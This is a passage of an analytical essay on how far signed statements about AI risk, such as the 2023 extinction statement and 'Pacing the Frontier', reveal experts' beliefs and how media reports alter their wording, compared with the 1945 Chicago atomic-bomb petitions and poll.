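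By November 2026, opinion seems to have moved towards slowing down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This figure is not directly comparable with the four in ten from 2025, because someone can oppose developing AI as fast as possible and still be content with the current speed. "Slowing or stopping" also covers both people who want a little more testing and people who want a permanent ban.

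Even so, a low signing rate proves little about what employees believe. Trask's figures give an overall rate of about 4% for the three employers. If half of their employees wanted to slow or stop frontier development, and only those people signed, a signing chance of about 8% would produce that rate. The request was milder than a slowdown, so more people could have agreed with it.

Someone who wants a quick answer might ask a chatbot how likely extinction is, or how likely experts think it is. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models' explanations often mentioned surveys or experts, so their answers probably reflect human estimates in their training data. Kauk warns that AI systems may therefore convey "a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among humans".

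### Company researchers and academics

A list confined to one part of a field is misleading if people elsewhere in the field think differently. Only employees of AI companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier*, and there is some evidence that they worry more than academics about the danger it describes. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025 and lasting 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviews covered whether AI would automate AI research and whether this could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last.

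Twenty of the 25 interviewees identified automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Almost all favoured measures to make companies more transparent, but they disagreed over regulatory "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response if crossed. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that automated AI research would lead to explosive growth. If academics in general share this scepticism, a statement warning of explosive growth would get a higher share of signatures inside the companies than outside, and readers of a company-only list would overestimate how much the whole field expects it.

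The figure of 20 out of 25 is poor evidence of how common the worry is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven took part. They found seven interviewees by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", eight through relevant conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts or recommendations from earlier interviewees. People who write about intelligence explosions are more likely than most to take them seriously, although some of the papers were critical and the interviewers asked interviewees to recommend people who might disagree. Krueger also had a stake in the subject because he initiated the 2023 extinction statement.

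The divide between companies and universities is harder to attribute to this recruitment, because both groups came from the same interested circles. But with only seven current employees of leading AI companies, four former employees and nine academics, three or four different people could have changed the result.

If the divide is real, it could have several causes. People who expect rapid progress may choose to work at AI companies, and working with others who expect it may strengthen their belief. Employees also know things that academics don't. Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable coding and research systems for internal use. To the extent this is already happening, employees have seen evidence that professors haven't, and their opinions should count for more.

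Researchers could separate these explanations by following people who change jobs. If professors already expected an intelligence explosion before they joined a company, selection would explain much of the gap. If they started to expect it only after seeing the company's unreleased models, readers should take the employees' signatures more seriously. A survey would have to question the same people before and after they moved. Four former employees in a set of interviews are far too few.

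### What makes a list strong evidence

A signature is better evidence of a person's belief if signing means giving something up. Suppose that in a field of 1,000 people, 300 are very worried and 400 are slightly worried. If signing a statement requires no sacrifice, and half of the first group and 40% of the second sign it, the list has 310 names. Fewer than half of them belong to people who are very worried. Now suppose that signing means giving up a job, and only 10% of the very worried people and 1% of the slightly worried people sign. The list then has 34 names, 30 of them from people who are very worried. This shorter list is a much worse guide to how many people in the field are worried, but a person on it is much more likely to be very worried.

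Most signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* gave up very little by signing. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a more demanding pledge, in which individual researchers would agree to pause their work under agreed conditions. How much a signature showed about a researcher's beliefs would depend on those conditions. If the pledge took effect only after 5,000 researchers had joined, the first hundred could sign without expecting to lose anything. If it took effect at 100, the ninety-ninth person to sign would have to be ready to stop work very soon.

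Names also help, because a reader who wonders what Nanda meant by signing can look up the 10% estimate. They can also check whether a signatory has relevant expertise, a commercial interest or a record of saying the opposite.

When readers know how many people could have signed a statement, they can work out what share did, which is especially useful if most signed. Suppose that 90 of the 100 researchers in a laboratory sign a warning. If the signatories mean it, between 90% and 100% of the laboratory must agree, whatever the signing chance. The same reasoning gives a range of about 10% to 100% for Anthropic. An organiser can narrow this range by asking every member of a small group and recording refusals, much as a poll of atomic scientists in Chicago did in 1945.

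The text must also be precise enough that a signature rules out some beliefs. Someone who signed "AI has at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction by 2100" could not later claim to have been worried only about unemployment, but few people would probably sign a statement that specific.

A short list of names is enough to show that at least one serious expert believes something. When Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement, they refuted the claim that no leading AI researcher thought the risk deserved attention, and another 300 names added little to that. But even 3,000 names are not enough to show that most AI researchers agree unless the reader knows how many people declined to sign.

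### Counter-statements

Opponents sometimes reply to a signed statement with one of their own. A counter-statement can show that qualified people disagree, which the original list can't. But comparing the number of signatures doesn't show which view is more common, because people on one side may be much more likely to sign than people on the other.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 experts accept a warning and the other 400 accept the reply to it. If 10% of the first group sign the warning and 30% of the second sign the reply, the warning gets 60 signatures and the reply gets 120. The minority view then appears to have twice as much support as the majority view. If these rates were reversed, the warning would get 180 signatures and the reply 40, and readers would think that 82% of experts accepted the warning when only 60% did.

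People who worry about a technology usually have more reason to organise a list than their opponents do, since they want something to change. Opponents may be satisfied with the status quo and see no need to sign anything, or they may prefer to speak for themselves. In September 2026, TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* presented experts who questioned the case for an AI slowdown, and reported that China had called the proposal a "Cold War tactic". Someone looking only for a rival list would miss this opposition.

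A statement that looks like a reply to another may be compatible with it. A researcher who wants openly available models now and a way to slow down later could support both *Pacing the Frontier* and the letter that Microsoft led in July 2026. Meta and its chief scientist therefore don't necessarily disagree, even though Meta signed one and its chief scientist signed the other.

When one person signs two statements that seem opposed, readers should first compare the operative sentences. If both can be true, the person may hold a more complicated view than either statement expresses, which is evidence that the debate doesn't divide neatly into two sides. If the sentences contradict each other, the person may have changed their mind between the two dates, signed one without reading it closely, or cared more about a statement's overall message than its exact wording. Vardi signed a pause letter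 he mostly disagreed with, which makes the last explanation quite plausible.

Adding up the signatures on overlapping statements also overcounts the signatories. If 300 people sign one statement, 200 sign another and 80 sign both, 420 people have signed at least one. A journalist who writes that 500 experts have taken sides is counting those 80 twice, though they are the people least likely to belong to either side.

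### Publishing a probability with each signature

An organiser could reveal much more about signatories' beliefs by asking each for a probability and publishing it next to their name. In the example of the two fields, one list would show 2% beside every name, and the other would show 2% beside half the names and 50% beside the rest. Everyone could still sign the same sentence, so the organiser wouldn't have to choose between broad support and information about how worried people are.

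The question would need a precise outcome, a date and an assumption about what governments and companies do. Kestin and Soares asked their audience to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the estimates. An expert who thinks governments are likely to intervene might put the risk at 30% on that assumption and at 5% overall. If some signatories gave the conditional estimate and others the overall one, the published figures would exaggerate their disagreement.

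The answer choices matter too. Kestin and Soares offered seven ranges, the lowest being "Under 5%". That was fine for an audience whose median answer was around 50%, but about half the researchers in the 2023 survey gave 5% or less. Experts would need several choices below that level, because a risk of 4% and a risk of one in 100,000 call for very different policies. Letting people write their own number or range would be simpler.

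The organiser should also collect every number on the launch list before showing any of them. Otherwise, people who have never thought carefully about the question may copy a number from someone they admire, and a chance agreement among the first few signatories could look like a consensus. Some people would refuse to give a number. A chief executive about to sell shares might not want to publish a 20% chance of human extinction, and a careful scientist might think that any figure is false precision. They could sign and leave the number blank, as long as the organiser reported how many had done so.

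Even complete numbers would describe only the people who signed. To learn about the whole field, the organiser would also have to invite a defined group and report the outcome of every invitation. Suppose an organiser invites 1,000 researchers, of whom 400 sign, 150 say they disagree and 450 don't reply. Between 40% and 85% of the group must then agree with the statement, depending on the views of those who didn't reply, which is already a narrower range than the one for Anthropic.

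The organiser could narrow the estimate further by contacting a random 50 of the 450 silent researchers and promising them confidentiality. If all 50 answered and 20 agreed, about 180 of the 450 would probably agree, bringing the total to 580 out of 1,000. Allowing for chance in who was picked, the true share would probably be between 52% and 64%. If the organiser also asked those 50 for a probability, readers could see whether the people who stayed off the list were less worried or just less willing to sign.

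The same method would help show whether experts in different countries agree. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying AI experts in the United States and China on which risks they expect and how best to reduce them. It predicts that the survey would currently produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but that it might uncover unexpected agreement between the two countries. *Pacing the Frontier* could not have revealed such agreement, because its signatories worked mostly for American companies and addressed their request to the US government.

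## How statements change when they are quoted

Most people never read a signed statement on the organiser's page. They read a shortened or paraphrased version in a headline, speech or footnote, and that version may contain a claim that many of the signatories would have refused to sign.

### How to check a quotation

Find a dated copy of the original, separate the operative sentence from the preamble, and ask five questions about both versions.

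1. Who is speaking? The later writer may have credited the signatories' words to the organiser, to their employers or to one famous person on the list.
2. What do they assert or ask? Compare the main verbs and their objects. "Develop tools" and "slow AI" are different requests.
3. How certain are they? Look for a "may" or "could" that has disappeared, and for a word like "urgent" that someone has added.
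4. Under what conditions? Note every "if", "until" and "before", and whether it comes from the operative sentence or the preamble.
5. How many are they? A total needs a date, and it should describe the kind of people who could sign.

A difference matters if someone could sincerely sign the original and still reject the later version.

### The extinction statement in the news and in speeches

An NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2023) said that hundreds of "tech leaders" had warned that AI "poses an existential threat to humanity". The signatories had endorsed the milder claim that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Someone who puts that risk at 1% could agree with that claim and still find NPR's version too strong. But NPR quoted the full 22-word statement immediately afterwards, so listeners could compare the two.

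Two days after the launch, Bruce Schneier, one of the signatories, objected to headlines in The New York Times and from the BBC. He wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had understood the statement to mean that AI belonged in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons. His complaint is weak because the headlines were closer to the text than his reading was: it makes little sense to call for mitigating a risk that doesn't exist. Still, his case shows that a reporter can get a statement's words right and be wrong about what a particular signatory believes.

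Politicians changed the sentence in other ways. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said people would be concerned by reports that AI posed existential risks like pandemics or nuclear wars, and that the government was "looking very carefully at this". The signatories had called pandemics and nuclear war "societal-scale risks", a weaker term than "existential". Karine Jean-Pierre, then the White House press secretary, told a reporter who asked about the statement that to seize AI's opportunities "we must first mitigate its risks". She used the signatories' verb but left out extinction, so her answer doesn't show that she agreed with them.

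Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement more exactly. The official transcript, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, shows that she read out the whole sentence correctly on 13 September 2023. But her introduction called it a warning about "very real threats" and attributed it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts", which leaves out the other public figures on the list. Soon afterwards she proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the one for climate science. The signatories hadn't asked for a panel, although a listener could easily have thought they had.

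Two days later, the Italian news agency ANSA (2023) reported that she had recalled a warning about the "urgent need" to mitigate the risk. Neither she nor the signatories had called the need urgent. ANSA put those words outside its quotation marks, so it didn't misquote anyone, but a reader who relied on this third-hand report would have got the certainty wrong.

Critics and supporters have also paraphrased the sentence loosely. In the newsletter piece *Existential Risk?*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote that "safe.org" had asserted it. This gets the web address of the organiser, the Center for AI Safety, wrong and makes the organiser the speaker, though he went on to mention the scientists who had signed. In a 2025 newsletter, the Center itself described the statement as "acknowledging AI extinction risks". "Acknowledging" implies that the risks are already established, which makes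 the signatories sound surer than the text does.

### "Broad consensus in the field"

Researchers often cite the statement as evidence of what experts in general think. For example, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They write that there is "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophic outcomes from misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what its developers intended) are a significant threat that people should address. In the next sentence they report that "hundreds of luminaries" signed the 2023 statement, and they quote it in full.

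In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 Science article by Bengio, Hinton and others as the source for the consensus, rather than the statement. That article presents the argument of a group of experts, not a poll of the field, and its abstract reports a lack of consensus about how to manage extreme risks from AI. The statement comes next, and most readers will take it as further proof of the consensus.

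The sentence supports part of the claim. "Should be addressed" is a fair, if anything cautious, paraphrase of "should be a global priority". But the signatories didn't mention misalignment. Someone who fears only that terrorists will use AI to design a virus could have signed, and that person's signature is not evidence of concern about misaligned AI. The sentence is also compatible with very different levels of worry. One signatory quoted in Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI* said it "sounds true" even if "you think the problem exists but is sorta under control".

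The list of signatories is weaker support for a claim of consensus than the sentence they signed. Nobody knows how many people declined to sign, and many who did sign work outside the field. A copy of the Center for AI Safety's list from 31 May 2023 divides them into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". The second group includes a co-founder of Skype, two Harvard law professors and Schneier. "Luminaries" describes this mixture well enough, but their agreement doesn't show a consensus in the field.

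Scher and colleagues cite better evidence in the same paragraph, the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Whether there is a consensus depends on how small a chance still counts as a "significant threat". There may well be one if a 1% chance is enough, but there clearly wasn't one among these respondents at 10%, since 62% put the chance lower. Scher and colleagues would have been safer giving the survey result and then saying that hundreds of scientists and public figures want the risk treated as a global priority.

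The conference version keeps the claim of consensus and dates the extinction statement to March 2023, the month of the pause letter, instead of May. The mistake is harmless, but checking the original page would have revealed it.

Scher and colleagues treat the 2025 superintelligence statement more carefully. They describe its signatories as "researchers, public figures, and members of the public", and present their treaty as one form the prohibition could take. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and make the United States and China the first members of its governing council. Signing the statement did not mean agreeing to either provision. Scher and colleagues do make one small change that is very common in summaries of the statement, writing that it calls for a prohibition "until" there is scientific consensus and public support. The statement's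 wording is "not lifted before", so the prohibition could continue even after both conditions were met.

### A slowdown, or a way to slow down?

*Pacing the Frontier* was harder to report accurately because its request contains no "if". The signatories ask for help in developing the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The preamble implies that the tools may never be used, since it says that society "may need the option to buy time". A reporter who reads only the request could honestly miss that condition.

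Many headlines left out the condition, including ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which is a CNN report, Euronews' *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026) and Washenko's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (2026). Notebookcheck's headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, also omits the condition, but the article's opening includes it. The headline on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), *1100名AI巨头员工联名上书，要求美国放慢AI发展速度* (2026), omits it too, and means that 1,100 employees of AI giants are demanding that the US slow AI down. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* were better.

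The table applies the five questions to these versions, with certainty and conditions in one column.

| Version | Who speaks | What they ask for | Certainty and conditions | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 29 July | Employees of frontier AI companies | US support for an effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development | "May need the option", in the preamble | 1,171 |
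| ABC7 Los Angeles, first paragraph | "Top staffers" | That the US government slow AI development | None | More than 1,000, later in the article |
| Euronews, headline | "The people building AI" | That governments "decelerate" the industry | None | None |
| Washenko, headline | AI company employees | Regulation | None | None |
| 凤凰网, first paragraph | Employees of leading AI companies | US support for a mechanism to control AI's pace | "When necessary" | More than 1,100 |
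| Notebookcheck, opening | Employees of four companies | Tools that would make it possible to slow AI | "If necessary" | More than 1,290 |
| Nolan, first paragraph | Employees, including senior executives | Help with building tools to slow AI | "If it ever becomes necessary" | More than 1,200 |
| Axios, 2 August | Frontier-lab employees | International tools for slowing AI | "If AI begins advancing beyond human control" | More than 1,200 |

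Replacing "pace" with "slow" is the least serious of these changes, because the preamble is about buying time and Anthropic told CNN that it welcomed agreement on tools to pace AI, "including the ability to slow it". Leaving out the tools matters much more, because it turns a request for the means to slow AI into a request to slow it. Dean Ball could sign only the first kind of request, since he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary.

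ABC7 Los Angeles gave the actual request in its second paragraph, so an attentive reader could see that the first was wrong. Euronews put "decelerate" in quotation marks, although the word does not appear in the statement. Readers will reasonably assume that the signatories used it, though editors sometimes use such marks to distance themselves from a claim. Axios kept a condition but made it more specific than the signatories had. Someone who wanted to slow down as soon as models became good at cyberattacks, long before anyone lost control of them, could have signed the original statement.

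Almost all the headlines also dropped "automated". The signatories were concerned with AI systems that do AI research, but of the headlines above, only The Decoder's shows this.

The Next Web reported the request accurately and stressed that it was "not a call to stop". But it ended with Leo Gao's comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", and called this the fix that "the whole letter turns on". Only Gao signed that comment. The Decoder used the comments better, quoting Danny Sawyer and others to show that "signing doesn't mean agreement".

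Some critics then attacked the altered request. The economist Christian Catalini, quoted by The Next Web, asked why China would wait if the US laboratories paced themselves. The signatories had asked for an international effort because they shared that worry. Catalini's objection is strong against a slowdown by American companies alone, which is not what they requested. Mowshowitz complained that many opponents began by ignoring the difference between preparing to intervene and intervening now.

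Supporters also read more into the text than was there. In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, New Jersey congressman Gottheimer (2026) called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road for AI" and said this was why he backed the letter. He was free to draw that conclusion, but the signatories hadn't asked for mandatory rules.

### What happened to "pace the frontier"

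By September, people were using the phrase for demands that went well beyond the July request. In a joint statement published by the New York State Assembly on 3 September, five state legislators wrote that coordinated initiatives "to pace the frontier of AI development" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They called on the laboratories to establish a jointly negotiated pacing framework "immediately", with independent verification.

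The legislators spoke for themselves and didn't cite the July statement, so they didn't misquote it. But the July signatories had addressed the US government, asked for tools and said that society "may" need them, while the legislators addressed the companies and wanted a working framework at once. Schulman, who had hoped the laboratories would start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, might have welcomed this, but other signatories might not have.

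*We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay Dario Amodei published on 12 September, argued that the industry should slow down and that "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger, TechRadar reported. In July, Amodei had signed a text saying that the world "may need the option". A writer who knows only the essay could easily assume that he and more than a thousand colleagues had already called for a slowdown in July. Checking the date of each text prevents this mistake.

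The replies also conflated the two requests. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted the Treasury's answer: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This responds to the September calls for a slowdown, but not to the July request, whose signatories had avoided the word "pause" and wanted tools that other countries could also adopt.

Chinese criticism is even easier to attach to the wrong text. TechRadar asked in its headline why China was calling "Pacing The Frontier" a "Cold War tactic", but the phrase quoted in the article is "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. Amodei had written in the same essay that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world, which gave Guo something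 confrontational to answer. The July statement doesn't mention China. Guo's words are therefore poor evidence that Beijing would reject an international effort to develop pacing tools.

### Researchers whom the pause letter cited

Organisers can also misuse other people's words. The first sentence of the pause letter says that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". A footnote lists the research, beginning with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell.

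All four objected within days. Bender pointed out that the paper is about large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, not hypothetical systems with human-competitive intelligence. In a joint response, the four agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wanted regulators to focus on the companies that build these systems and the harm the systems were already doing. Mitchell also told Reuters that the letter treated questionable ideas as given, in a way that benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters.

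Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut also objected to the letter, Reuters reported. She had co-written a paper, also cited in the footnote, arguing that present-day AI could worsen dangers such as climate change and nuclear war. She argued that AI doesn't need to reach human-level intelligence to do this. But Dan Hendrycks, whose work was cited in the same footnote, defended the letter and told Reuters that it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences.

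Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that citing someone meant only that they endorsed that particular sentence, not the whole letter. The citation of Bender's paper fails even that reasonable rule, because she objected to the sentence itself. The institute could have written that research had shown "risks from current language models" and cited the paper. It could also have sent the sentence to everyone cited in the footnote before the launch. Bender would probably still have opposed the letter, but she could not have said that it misrepresented her work.

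### Why the changes recur, and what a drafter can do

Headlines drop conditions partly because drafters put them in complicated sentences. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for the government to support an effort to develop tools that would make pacing possible, and an editor with room for ten words will skip to the end. "Pace" also sounds odd in a headline, so editors replace the drafters' carefully chosen verb with a more familiar one. The Next Web kept the meaning by including just three more words, "a way to". A drafter can supply a similarly short version, put "if it becomes necessary" in the operative sentence, and add a plain line such as "We are not asking for a slowdown now." *Pacing the Frontier* has no such line, so reporters had to work out for themselves whether it called for an immediate slowdown.

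The short description that a site supplies for link previews deserves the same care. For *Pacing the Frontier* it is "A statement from over 1000 employees of frontier AI companies", which describes the signatories but leaves out what they asked for.

Quoted totals become outdated because the list keeps growing after an article is published. Notebookcheck wrote that more than 1,290 employees had signed on 28 July, but akrolsmir's copy from that day shows 1,134 signatories, so the larger number must have come from a later visit to the page. *Pacing the Frontier* makes this worse by putting the running total in the line under the request. The "full text" that Mowshowitz reprinted ends with 1,224 employees, while the site had shown 1,171 a little earlier, so two people could copy the statement exactly and still give different totals. A drafter should keep the total out of the text, publish a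 fixed launch figure, and list later totals by date.

News reports name the famous signatories instead of giving the full list because readers recognise them. "The names are the story," The Next Web wrote, and it soon shifted from the employees to their employers, saying that "many of the same firms want brakes". Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, did something similar when he objected, "It is their company. They could just stop." This is a fair challenge to Amodei, but a recruiter or a junior engineer on the same list can't stop Anthropic. Organisers encourage the confusion when they send journalists only the best-known names. They could state in one sentence of the press release how many signatories lead companies, do research or do other work, though they would have to ask for job titles on the form.

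Preambles often contain the most striking lines, so reporters quote them. ABC7 Los Angeles attributed the warning about AI accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" to "the signees", which was reasonable because the warning appeared under the heading "Statement". If signatories endorse only the request, a line saying so directly above it would be hard for a journalist to miss. Each personal comment needs a similar label beside it, because people copy comments like Gao's without the general notice at the top of the section.

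## Nuclear weapons: petitions and manifestos since 1945

In June and July 1945, scientists at one laboratory in Chicago wrote a report, signed a petition and voted in a poll, all about whether and how the United States should use the atomic bomb against Japan. Readers can therefore compare the petition's signatures with a vote, which they cannot do for *Pacing the Frontier* because they have no secret ballot of AI company employees.

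The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago was part of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the atomic bomb. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that the laboratory's staff had largely solved their main technical problems, so they had more time than their colleagues at Los Alamos to discuss what would come next. Many had joined the project because they feared a German bomb, and Germany surrendered in May 1945.

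### The Franck Report

James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Nazi Germany, chaired a committee of seven that finished its report on 11 June. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons could not last, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic physics and other countries might catch up in eight to ten years. It argued that international control of these weapons would be the best protection, but that a surprise attack on Japan could destroy the trust such control would require.

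The committee therefore proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could then use it against Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. But if international control looked hopeless, even a demonstration might be a mistake, because it would start an arms race that the United States had good reason to delay.

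Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, sent the report to Secretary of War Henry Stimson with a covering memo. Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that Compton described it as seeking to outlaw the bomb's use in war and didn't mention the conditions under which the committee would have accepted an attack. Compton also complained that the report ignored the lives an attack might save, although Franck and his colleagues had written that "the saving of American lives" might be outweighed by the loss of other countries' confidence. Four days later, a panel of four scientists, including Compton, rejected the report's position and advised Stimson that there was "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

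The public first read the report in 1946, after military censors had changed it. Wellerstein (2012, *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*) found that they had removed political passages as well as technical ones. One deleted sentence appears to say that an early, unannounced attack might make other nations regard the United States as "a nascent Germany", though Wellerstein isn't certain of the word "nascent". The original also described the bomb as a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb, which the censors changed to a thousand times. Years later the Army historian Louis Morton quoted the scientists as writing "a thousand" (Morton, 1990, *The Decision To Use the Atomic Bomb*), which matched the published version.

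### Two drafts of Szilard's petition

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist on Franck's committee, had been one of the first to see that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. In July he began collecting signatures for a petition at the laboratory and sent copies to colleagues elsewhere. In the covering letter, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* (Szilard, 1945), he admitted that the chance of influencing events might be small. He mainly wanted a large number of scientists to go "clearly and unmistakably on record" as opposing the bomb's use on moral grounds.

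In the letter, Szilard also asked that every member of each group have a chance to sign. If the group leaders had given everyone that chance and recorded the refusals, historians could have calculated a signing rate. Szilard called the people working on atomic power "a sample of the population" and argued that only they could form an opinion, because the public didn't know the bomb existed. They were far from a representative sample, but his second point is strong, because pollsters could not have asked the public about a secret weapon.

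The first draft, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), asks for more than its preamble supports. The last paragraph asks the president to rule out atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war", with no exceptions, but an earlier paragraph opposes their use only until Japan knows the surrender terms and has had a chance to accept them. Someone who would accept an attack after Japan refused could agree with the preamble and still object to the request.

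Eighteen scientists at the Clinton Laboratories in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, signed a petition supporting Szilard's text except for its last paragraph. Kirstein reports that their replacement paragraph would have let the president use the bomb after convincing warnings that a new weapon would be used if surrender was refused.

Szilard's final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), is dated 17 July. Its operative sentence contains the condition that the United States not use atomic bombs unless it has published detailed terms and Japan, knowing them, has refused to surrender. Szilard also removed a comparison between American air raids on Japanese cities and German raids on England, and a line calling atomic bombs "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities".

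The first draft had 59 signatures in Chicago, and the final one had 70, including Szilard's. The softer wording may have won eleven more signatures, but Szilard also had two more weeks to persuade people. He later remembered only about 53 signatures on the first draft.

Compton later wrote that the first draft had called for "outright rejection" of the bomb, and that opposition in the laboratory forced Szilard to approve its use under certain conditions. Kirstein calls this a myth because both drafts allowed for an attack if Japan refused to surrender. But Compton's description fits the first draft's operative sentence, at least for that phase of the war, while Kirstein's fits its preamble, a difference the Oak Ridge scientists evidently thought mattered.

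Other writers have credited Szilard with demanding a demonstration of the bomb, but neither draft mentions one. These writers were probably thinking of the Franck Report. Szilard told Compton that even the signatories disagreed about a demonstration, with some wanting one soon, to avoid making other countries suspicious, and others wanting to wait until the government had a policy for the arms race that might follow.

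### How many people signed?

The July petition has 70 names, but historians and officials have published many different totals. Szilard himself repeatedly gave 67. Morton gives 64, the National Security Archive gives about 68, and *Unexpected Opposition*, a history on the site atomicarchive.com, gives 88. Kirstein found one book that gives 155, which is close to the total for all the petitions at Chicago and Oak Ridge combined.

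Counts of the signers differ mainly because Szilard circulated nine copies of the petition, each with between two and fourteen signatures. A historian who missed one copy could undercount by a dozen. The National Archives also hold a combined list of all 70 signers and their jobs. They include the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner, several biologists, a technician, and Mildred Ginsberg, whose job title was "computer" because she did calculations. Ten of the 70 were women.

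Szilard tried to keep the signatories' names from the project's managers. He put the signed copy in a separate envelope and asked that only people authorised to open President Harry Truman's mail see it. He failed, and officials later drew up lists that marked each signatory "Important" or "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, thinks officials used the lists for retaliation. Kirstein found no evidence of a purge, but considers the lists part of a continuing security operation. Truman never saw the petition.

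Two chemists at Oak Ridge, George Parker and D. S. Ballantine, wrote a "counterpetition". They accused Szilard of endangering the project's security and claimed to share the feelings of people with sons and daughters at the front. Only those two signed it, so it shows that some people in the laboratories supported immediate use of the bomb, but not how many. A ballot was much more useful for estimating that number.

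### The Chicago poll

Compton asked Farrington Daniels, a senior chemist at the laboratory, to find out what its scientists thought. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) describes taking secret copies of the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to members of their groups one at a time. Each person put the number of their preferred option in an envelope. Nobody had to sign or see how a colleague had voted.

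The voters chose the procedure closest to their own view of how any new weapons "should be used in the Japanese war", as worded in Foreign Policy In Focus' *If They'd Listened to the Scientists, We Might Not Need to Observe*. They cast 150 votes.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in the way that is militarily "most effective in bringing about prompt Japanese surrender", at minimum human cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
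| 2. "Give a military demonstration in Japan", then a "renewed opportunity for surrender before full use of the weapon" | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new opportunity for surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| 4. "Withhold military use of the weapons", but demonstrate their effectiveness in public | 16 | 11% |
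| 5. Keep the weapons as secret as possible and "refrain from using them in this war" | 3 | 2% |

Excluding two divisions that Daniels didn't poll, about two thirds of the laboratory's academic staff voted, a far higher response rate than the roughly 15% for the 2023 survey of AI researchers. But the section chiefs showed the questions only to "some" of their people, and a chief could have favoured those who shared his views. Daniels's memo, as transcribed, dates the vote to "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but 18 July was a Wednesday. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) puts the poll before the first test explosion on 16 July, so Thursday 12 July is much more likely. If so, the scientists voted before anyone knew for certain that the bomb would work.

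The most popular option, a "military demonstration," was also the least clear. Kirstein notes that the phrase could mean a limited strike on a military target with few civilians nearby, but that people also used it as a euphemism for bombing cities. Compton had used it in something like the second sense in June, when he warned Stimson that failing to make one might lengthen the war. The committee advising Stimson wanted to hit a war plant or military installation surrounded by homes, which some officials would have called a military target.

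On one reading, the United States carried out option 2 in August, when it dropped one bomb on Hiroshima, called on Japan to surrender, and dropped another on Nagasaki three days after the first. On the other reading, the option was meant to prevent an attack like Hiroshima, because destroying a city is already "full use". A voter who imagined an explosion over a naval base and one who imagined it over a city centre would both have chosen option 2.

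Adding the options together produces several majorities, each of which could support a different policy.

| What the voters appear to favour | Options added | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding the first bomb used for persuasion over Japan | 1 and 2 | 92 | 61% |
| Some kind of demonstration before full use, or instead of it | 2, 3 and 4 | 124 | 83% |
| Something other than immediate full use | 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 127 | 85% |
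| Full use, at least if Japan still refused to surrender | 1, 2 and 3 | 131 | 87% |

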